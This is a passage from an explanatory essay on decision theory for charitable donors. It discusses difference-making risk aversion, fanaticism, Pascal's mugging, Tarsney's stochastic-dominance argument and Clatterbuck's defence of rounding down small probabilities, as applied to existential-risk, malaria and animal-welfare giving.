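Greaves and her co-authors suspected that people with this attitude want their lives to have meaning. Someone who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, while someone who devotes her life to preventing an extinction that was never going to happen may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing. The authors doubted that this motive was coherent in people who hope to find meaning through benevolence, since it leads them to act against benevolence.

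Clatterbuck replied that the attitude need not be about oneself. She imagined a philanthropist, Jane, who moves millions of dollars from fighting child malnutrition to helping farmed insects, although she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the insects are sentient. An onlooker who doesn't care whether Jane's life has meaning might still protest that the money is almost certainly doing nothing. Clatterbuck found the appeal to meaning more plausible for humanity as a whole. If people spent all their resources on shrimp that feel nothing, or on averting an AI catastrophe that was never going to occur, they would waste goodwill and knowledge as well as money. But applying the appeal to humanity gives less support to an individual donor who prefers to fight malaria, because humanity working together has a much better chance of preventing extinction than she has alone.

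She also appealed to the value of actually causing something good. Many people blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who took the same risk and got home safely. They may also give more credit to an act that did good than to one that only might have. But people make these judgements with hindsight. Both drivers had the same reason not to drive, so it is unclear why such judgements should guide a choice before anyone knows its result.

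A commenter on the forum pressed her on this point with a story from MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, tells a version of it in *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*. An eager bystander pushes the paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but permanently damages the person's spine. With the paramedics' help, the person would have recovered fully. If being the cause of a rescue is always valuable, the bystander seems to have had some reason to push the paramedics aside.

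Clatterbuck called this a very difficult objection and suggested two changes. Perhaps it matters that someone makes a difference, and not just that the world turns out well, but it does not matter who. Or perhaps people deserve credit only if they raise the chance of the good outcome, or at least do not lower it. She admitted that she did not fully understand how causation bears on these principles. The first change deals with the bystander, but it also weakens a donor's reason to insist on a safe project of her own, because other people's successes now matter just as much.

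The objection applies to this defence of the attitude but not to the formula Clatterbuck and Duffy used, which counts pushing the paramedics aside as harm.

Another case in the paper is a problem even for this comparative way of measuring a difference. Jon can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, his help will save six people and fourteen others will die. If it is mild, his help will save two and one other will die. If he wants to make the biggest possible difference, he has a reason to hope for the severe landslide. Greaves and her co-authors concede that he cannot act on this hope, because if he controlled the landslide's severity, the extra deaths would count towards the difference he made.

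Clatterbuck's last suggestion locates the value in the world instead of in the agent. Many people think a life that rises from misery to joy is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total happiness. It may likewise be good in itself for the world to improve. But improvement over time is not the same as a difference from what would otherwise have happened. Someone who prevents extinction averts an enormous decline, but she may leave the world no better than it was the day before. And if improvement does make the world better, a benevolent donor can include it in the value of each outcome, so she still has the same reason to avoid dominated options.

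### The pull of doing nothing

Michael St. Jules, writing on the forum in December 2024, had substantial sympathy for something like difference-making risk aversion but rejected the standard version, citing both Clatterbuck and Greaves. That version compares every option with a default, usually doing nothing. He argued that people who care only about consequences have no reason to give inaction this special role, and he illustrated the problem with the example of a possible tornado.

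| | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (tornado) | 1 (no tornado) |
| Act | 1 (no tornado) | 0 (tornado) |

The two states are equally likely, so a tornado is equally likely whether or not the agent acts. But acting makes a difference of +1 in one state and −1 in the other. With r(p) = p², acting scores −0.5, while doing nothing scores zero by definition. If acting also did some good for certain, the agent would choose it only if that good outweighed half the harm of a tornado, even though any extra good at all would make acting the dominant option.

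This is a serious problem for Clatterbuck's practical defence, which assumes that a careful donor can watch for links between background and payoffs. If tiny disturbances can change where storms strike, nearly every act creates such a link, including a donation for bednets. A cautious donor who considered all these effects might refuse to fund malaria work too and keep her money. Duffy's model avoids this result because it leaves out indirect effects. A commenter on Clatterbuck's post gave a more concrete example: saving human lives may mean more animals are farmed for meat, so a donor who cares about animals might consider bednets riskier than helping shrimp.

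The attitude also discourages changing plans. Suppose a funder is about to back a project with even odds of doing 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. With r(p) = p², starting the project scores −5. Persuading the funder to cancel it also scores −5, because cancelling might lose the 10 units of good. St. Jules's own example was persuading a large foundation to spend less on changing people's diets, which could greatly help or harm wild animals. He thought a donor with recurring payments would be similarly reluctant to change them, and this looked to him like status quo bias.

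He proposed several repairs. One gives less than proportional weight to large harms as well as to large benefits, so that fear of backfire no longer prevents action. He expected this repair to favour near-term work. Another compares the worst outcome of each option with the worst outcome of the default, and the best with the best. Acting and doing nothing then tie in the tornado case, and the donor never chooses a dominated option. But she no longer considers what her act would change in each state, which was much of the appeal of thinking about differences.

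Other repairs use each option in turn as the baseline for the rest, and these can favour long shots even more than expected value does. One example is the choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The long shot will almost certainly save one person fewer than the sure rescue, but the sure rescue has a tiny chance of saving 999,999 fewer than the long shot. St. Jules modelled risk aversion as diminishing returns, which makes one enormous loss count for far more than small losses with the same total, so his model strongly favours the long shot. He guessed, without a proof, that any function with diminishing returns would give this result. Under most of these repairs, the ranking of two options can also depend on whether a third is available.

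Buchak's formula gives a less extreme result. Suppose the donor scores each option against the other and subtracts one score from the other. With r(p) = p², the effects of risk aversion cancel exactly, and she ranks the two options by expected value. With an exponent of 2.6, about the most risk aversion Buchak has suggested is reasonable, the long shot is worth 1.3 sure lives. With Duffy's moderate setting, it is worth about 0.77. That discount is small compared with the effect of the original version in Clatterbuck's malaria example, which raised the required payoff by a factor of more than 13,000 on Duffy's setting and 50 million with r(p) = p². A donor who revises her risk aversion in this way therefore loses most of her reason to prefer spending on malaria.

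### Whose difference, and what counts as one?

Clatterbuck left open whether donors should be cautious about what they achieve individually or about what a community achieves together. In her malaria example, a single donor with r(p) = p² would choose the existential-risk donation only if its payoff exceeded 2.5 quadrillion. Suppose instead that a million such donors care about their joint difference, that each existential-risk donation lowers the risk by the same amount, and that the malaria donations succeed or fail independently. A million malaria donations have a risk-weighted value of about 499,700, close to their expected value of 500,000. A million existential-risk donations have a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, which gets a weight of one in 10,000, so they are the better choice if the payoff exceeds about five billion. If each life counts as one unit, saving everyone now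 alive would be enough, even without counting future generations.

Greaves and her co-authors note that collective defeat cannot occur within a group whose members are cautious about the difference they make together. But like Charlotte, they ask why the group should be limited to any particular size. Charlotte argued that once the group includes everyone, caution about its difference becomes caution about the state of the world. That is avoid-the-worst risk aversion, which favours existential-risk work as long as extinction is among the worst outcomes.

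Clatterbuck also asked whether lowering the chance of a catastrophe counts as making a difference, or whether a donor has to prevent one. Duffy's scores had already varied greatly with the answer. In the malaria example, a donor who counts a change in probability as a difference, and is sure how large the change is, needs no larger a payoff than an expected-value maximizer does. Counting changes in probability would not help projects for shrimp, because if shrimp are not sentient, nothing done for them raises the objective chance of a good outcome. Existential-risk work would therefore compare more favorably with both malaria work and projects for animals of doubtful sentience.

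But a donor who accepts this answer can no longer rely on some of Clatterbuck's reasons for caring about difference-making. Someone who lowers the chance of a catastrophe that was never going to happen is not the actual cause of its absence. Clatterbuck's example of humanity wasting its resources on an imaginary AI catastrophe also assumes that lowering a probability is not enough to make a difference.

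## Does risk aversion escape fanaticism and Pascal's mugging?

A donor who counts a change in probability as a difference still has to decide how small a change is worth paying for. Expected value maximization sets no lower limit, so it leads to fanaticism, which means preferring a chance of a large enough good to any certain modest good, however small the chance. Discomfort with this result was a main reason Rethink Priorities looked at alternatives in the CURVE sequence. But risk aversion does not remove fanaticism. In Clatterbuck's malaria example, it raised the payoff the long shot needed but did not rule it out. The same happens with any long shot unless the donor's risk function gives its probability no weight.

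Pascal's mugging illustrates the problem. In Clatterbuck's version, a stranger asks for a wallet containing $1 and promises to return with $1 billion tomorrow. An expected-value maximizer who values every dollar equally hands over the wallet if she thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is more than one in a billion. If she were instead risk-averse, with r(p) = p², the chance would have to be more than about one in 32,000. But if she puts the chance at one in a billion, the stranger can still get the wallet by promising more than a billion billion dollars.

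A risk-averse agent's best protection against the stranger is to trust him less as he promises more. If he promises 100 times as much, an expected-value maximizer has to find the promise at least 100 times less believable, while an agent with r(p) = p² has to find it only ten times less believable. Risk aversion therefore helps somewhat against promises, but it makes matters worse if the stranger threatens a catastrophe. An agent who applies p² to the value of the whole world gives a tiny chance of catastrophe about twice its usual weight, so she will pay to avert a threat half as large as the one that would move an expected-value maximizer.

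### JKM's defence of expected value

JKM, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* (2023), the forum's main review of the series, that risk aversion leads to plainly poor decisions and does not even avoid fanaticism. He granted that fanaticism is counterintuitive but thought the alternatives had serious problems too. For example, contractualism, a moral theory the series also considered, can favour spending a billion dollars to save one life for certain over spending it to save far more lives almost certainly.

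JKM also thought that expected value had the strongest justification of any decision theory, and cited the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. This doesn't fully support his claim because, as Tarsney (2018) pointed out in *Exceeding Expectations*, the function may rise in any way with the number of lives saved, so a donor can satisfy the conditions and still be extremely risk-averse about lives.

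Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, agrees that the usual arguments do not favour maximizing expected value over risk-averse alternatives. He argues instead, independently of the debate about CURVE, that over a long series of decisions all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer to maximize expected value every time. As with Thoma's argument, it is unclear how far this applies to extinction, which can happen only once.

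The sequence's empirical work influenced JKM more than its models of risk aversion. He came to think that existential-risk work has astronomical value only if several doubtful things are true. The value of the future must grow fast, for instance because humanity settles other planets. Risk must be concentrated in a few periods and low afterwards. And the work must reduce risk for a long time, although Muñoz Morán had suggested that its effects were unlikely to last more than 50 years. Another post in the series listed 18 premises that might be needed just to support the second condition, all of them controversial to some degree.

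JKM concluded that the case for existential-risk work looked increasingly fanatical, which troubled him even though he defended expected value. He wondered whether these doubts might not apply to some projects that steer humanity towards one lasting state instead of another, for example by influencing the values of the first artificial general intelligence. He said he would keep recommending existential-risk work, "albeit with a bit more trepidation".

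### Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty

JKM objected that cautious donors can still be fanatical. Tarsney's argument, which predates the CURVE posts, implies that in most cases they should not be cautious at all if they care about the whole world. He starts from the rule that a rational agent never chooses a stochastically dominated option. This rule also holds in Buchak's theory. He then adds a background value B to each option's own payoff, where B is highly uncertain and independent of the agent's choice.

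Take a gamble with even odds of saving two lives or causing one death. Compared with doing nothing, it changes the chance that the world's total value reaches a given level x by

½ × P(x − 2 ≤ B < x) − ½ × P(x ≤ B < x + 1)

The gamble can raise the world's total value to x or above if the background value B is up to two lives below x, and can lower the total below x if B exceeds x by less than one life. When B is spread widely enough, it is more likely to fall in the two-life range below x than in the one-life range above it. If this holds for every x, the gamble dominates doing nothing. The comparison could fail at some extreme values if the probability of B falls off faster than exponentially there.

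Even modest uncertainty about B can bring the probability at which a gamble dominates close to the probability at which it has the higher expected value. Tarsney imagined an agent who is 95% sure that B lies within 500 lives of its average. He kept the chance of causing a death at one half and varied the chance of saving two lives. The gamble has a higher expected value than doing nothing if that chance is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if the chance is above about 0.2523. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected-value threshold falls to 0.00025, but the dominance threshold falls only to about 0.003, which is twelve times as high.

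Tarsney uses this gap to avoid fanaticism. He proposes that a choice is rational if and only if no other option dominates it. Below a certain probability, a long shot cannot dominate a sure rescue, however large its payoff. *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, a forum post explaining his argument, puts this probability at roughly the sure benefit divided by the width of the range that contains the middle half of the agent's estimates of B. Someone sceptical enough of the mugger can therefore rationally keep her wallet, although she can also rationally hand it over.

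Tarsney thinks the range is enormous, because nobody knows how large the universe is, how many beings it contains or how well they live. He considered a billion lives a safe minimum. With that range and exponential tails, Clatterbuck's malaria donor has little room to be risk-averse. If a successful malaria donation saves one life, the existential-risk donation dominates it once averting the catastrophe is worth more than about 52 million lives, just above the 50 million that an expected-value maximizer requires. In the simple model, where the future had only two possible values, the malaria donation could not be dominated. But if the existential-risk donation's chance of success were one in ten billion instead of one in 100 million, no payoff would be large enough for it to dominate.

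The same reasoning weakens Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction. His model includes humanity's whole future but nothing beyond it. If the model also includes an independent background value with exponential tails, the Happy Future Fund stochastically dominates the Quiet End Foundation once the middle half of the donor's estimates of that value spans about 3 × 10¹⁸ of Pettigrew's units, less than a third of the value of his long happy future. Buchak's theory respects stochastic dominance, so no amount of risk aversion could then reverse the ranking.

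This is one half of Clatterbuck's dilemma about background value. Counting background value leaves little room for risk aversion, but ignoring it can lead to dominated choices. She was not sure that Tarsney's argument was sound. In many of his cases, neither option would dominate if the agent knew the exact background value, whatever that value was. One option dominates only because the agent doesn't know it. Clatterbuck thought one could take this as a sign that something is wrong with the agent's preferences, or with this way of handling uncertainty.

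A commenter on her post suggested that someone who finds Tarsney's conclusion too fanatical could reject stochastic dominance and keep only state-by-state dominance. This weaker rule forbids an option only if another is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Difference-making REU with r(p) = p² obeys it, because an option that leaves the world better in a given state also makes a bigger difference in that state. Rejecting stochastic dominance would be a big concession, though, since Tarsney knew of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits stochastically dominated options.

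His own theory also has strange results, such as that whether someone may refuse a risky rescue can depend on how uncertain she is about life in distant galaxies. A commenter on the forum summary objected that, without background uncertainty, the theory allows an agent to prefer an even chance of losing 10²⁰ units to a sure loss of ten. According to the summary, the argument may not apply to people who care about the difference they make rather than the total good in the universe.

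### Clatterbuck's defence of rounding down

Rounding down, which means treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, blocks fanaticism directly. Clatterbuck defended a version of it in the CRAFT sequence in 2024. In reply to a comment, Clatterbuck said the team had focused on rounding down instead of a ceiling on utility because people probably do round down in practice and a ceiling seems to conflict with common theories of value.

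If a driver rounded the chance of a crash down to zero for each inch of a trip to the shop, a one-in-100,000 risk for the whole trip would disappear from the calculation. Rethink Priorities' portfolio builder avoids this by ranking outcomes by value and cutting off the extremes. For gains, this is equivalent to using Buchak's formula with a risk function that stays at zero until the probability reaches a threshold. Rounding down can therefore be seen as an extreme form of risk aversion, and the flat part of the function prevents fanaticism.

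Clatterbuck distinguished small probabilities that are known from those that partly reflect ignorance. A gambler at a well-run casino knows the chance that the roulette wheel will stop on 12. If she suspects that the wheel is rigged, her estimate also reflects her ignorance about how it works. Pascal's mugging resembles the second case. Nobody has evidence that one mugger in a billion keeps his word, and the figure is based only on a vague sense that he might. Clatterbuck defended rounding down only for vague probabilities, and left open whether people should ever ignore known ones.

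Her reason is that evidence has a limited resolution. A ruler marked in centimetres cannot show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide, and everyday evidence cannot separate a chance of one in a billion from one in two billion. The philosopher Bradley Monton showed why this matters by imagining a second mugger who might come along and offer $2 billion if the victim refuses the first. Suppose the victim thinks the first mugger has a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping his promise. She should then keep her wallet for the second mugger if the chance that he appears and pays is above one in two billion, but she cannot tell whether it is.

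### Four objections

Critics say that rounding down ignores outcomes that matter. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell imagined an asteroid that will end all life on Earth unless people stop it. They can take a billion separate, moderately costly actions, such as firing missiles, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody will act. Yet if the chances are independent, a billion missiles would have about a 63% chance of saving the world.

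Chappell accepted rounding the chance of a reward down to zero in Pascal's mugging, where that chance reflects doubt about whether the mugger could deliver the reward at all. The philosopher Petra Kosonen offers a reply to his asteroid case, which is to judge all the missiles together. The same approach gives no reason to pay the mugger, because if he has no magical powers, paying him a billion times achieves nothing.

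Clatterbuck found the case hardest when the missiles' chance of success is vague, perhaps anywhere from zero to one in 900 million. Her best answer was that people may act on any estimate their evidence allows and may choose it for practical reasons. Since wasting a missile is far less serious than losing the world, they should use a high estimate. This answer is risky for her view, because a mugger can also raise the stakes. Other remote possibilities, such as a second mugger, protect the mugger's victim by giving him reasons not to pay. Clatterbuck therefore thought rounding down more reasonable when both acting and not acting carry remote dangers, for example if terrorists might steal the missile and steer the asteroid towards Earth.

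Rounding down also gives no guidance for choosing between chances below the threshold. For example, someone might be offered two free missile launchers, one with a one-in-a-billion chance of success and the other with half that chance. If they round both chances to zero, they have no reason to prefer the better launcher. Clatterbuck replied that treating two chances alike is correct if the evidence cannot distinguish them, and that the person may stop rounding for that decision if it can. But Clatterbuck then needs to explain when to stop rounding.

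Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) presents a deeper objection, developed independently of Clatterbuck. Saving ten billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving ten billion times as many with probability 0.999998 seems better still. The principle he calls Minimal Tradeoffs says that some large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for some slight fall in the probability. After enough of these trades, the probability drops below any threshold. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last long shot is better than the certain rescue. Someone who rounds down small probabilities has to refuse one of these trades, although each seems clearly worth making.

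Clatterbuck answered that the principle may hold at every probability, even where people can no longer apply it. When a reader pressed her, she called Wilkinson's other points against a threshold "really persuasive" and added that if people knew the tiny probabilities precisely, perhaps they should trade them for larger payoffs. Her defence is therefore compatible with fanaticism when the probabilities are known, so it only partly satisfies people who find fanaticism absurd in principle.

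The last objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. The existential-risk donation in Clatterbuck's malaria example has a one in 100 million chance of success, which is exactly the threshold in the asteroid case. A slight change in the estimate would determine whether its enormous payoff counted fully or not at all. Clatterbuck proposed basing the threshold on the resolution of the evidence, but acknowledged that how uncertain a person must be before rounding down would still be somewhat arbitrary.

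A commenter replied that she had only moved the problem. He also thought that choosing an estimate because of the stakes looked like motivated reasoning if it was meant as a view about what to believe, and like an ordinary decision rule otherwise. Clatterbuck answered that real people have to weigh the limits of their knowledge, the consequences of error and their past record, and that probably no simple theory could specify exactly when to round. She conceded that this was probably not very satisfying. The commenter pointed out that a decision theory could be just as vague and sensitive to context, which makes it hard to see what advantage her version has. He suggested spreading one's confidence over many possible thresholds, so that not everything depends on a single cut-off.

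### Does rounding down affect existential-risk work?

Clatterbuck said she was not claiming that an AI catastrophe, or any other outcome that worries donors, is extremely unlikely. She expected rounding down small probabilities to reduce the value of existential-risk work somewhat, because more of that value may come from unlikely outcomes. But she recommended rounding down only where people have little specific evidence about the probabilities and several remote possibilities could change the decision. She described the result as a call for care in using expected value and considered it only a modest revision.

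Her defence applies more to a single donation than to the danger itself. A donor may have good reason to think a catastrophe is fairly likely but not know whether her money has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. Whether the donor may ignore that chance depends on how donations combine. Donations that each independently add a little protection resemble Chappell's missiles, and donors should judge them together. But if they all support an approach that either works or is mistaken from the start, they resemble repeated payments to the mugger. Clatterbuck also warned against counting the small chance that a technology averts an AI catastrophe while ignoring the small chance that it hastens one.

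### Uncertainty about the decision theory itself

More recent defenders of fanaticism argue that it needs no remedy. *Why I'm a fanatic*, a forum post from 2025, attributes resistance to fanaticism partly to people's poor grasp of very small risks and very large numbers. It also argues that anyone who avoids fanaticism must give up transitivity, dominance or the idea that events in isolated places, such as ancient Egypt, have no bearing on what is better today. It concludes that people should favour actions like reducing existential risk, even when the chance of success is tiny. The post makes a general case and does not answer Clatterbuck by name.

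Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, likewise argues that the intuitions against fanaticism can't be maintained in full generality. Barrett (2024), by contrast, defends the common-sense view against the recent arguments for fanaticism in *In Defence of Moderation*. *Against being fanatical*, another forum post, proposes using a different decision procedure wherever the usual one recommends something that sounds crazy, and accepts that this makes the theory less simple. None of these works responds to Clatterbuck's posts.

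People who are unsure which side is right may still end up acting like fanatics. JKM favours maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each action under every theory, weighting the scores by one's confidence in each theory and choosing the action with the highest total. He has more confidence in expected value than in any of its rivals, and he argued that if existential-risk work is hugely valuable under that theory, it will outweigh everything else. Another defence of fanaticism, posted on the forum in 2025, argues similarly that fanaticism dominates under moral uncertainty. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers it a problem that maximizing expected choiceworthiness inherits fanaticism from expected value theory.

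Duffy's scores show that the method need not favour existential-risk work, because a theory that heavily penalizes possible harm can outweigh expected value. Her columns use different units, but suppose a donor treats them as comparable and divides their confidence between expected value and difference-making REU. The long-term risky project scores 100,000 under expected value and about −200,000 under difference-making REU, so it beats the chicken campaigns only if the donor is more than about 67% confident in expected value. The long-term conservative project does less badly under difference-making REU and needs only about 15% confidence in expected value.

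Clatterbuck noted that some ways of handling this uncertainty favour splitting money between long shots and projects that are nearly sure to make a difference. For example, a donor could divide her budget among the theories in proportion to her confidence in each. Given Duffy's scores, a donor who was 60% confident in expected value and 40% confident in difference-making REU would then give 60% of her money to the risky existential-risk project and 40% to the chicken campaigns. Clatterbuck acknowledged that under other methods the expected value of the long shots might outweigh any concern about making a difference. She left the choice between these methods open.
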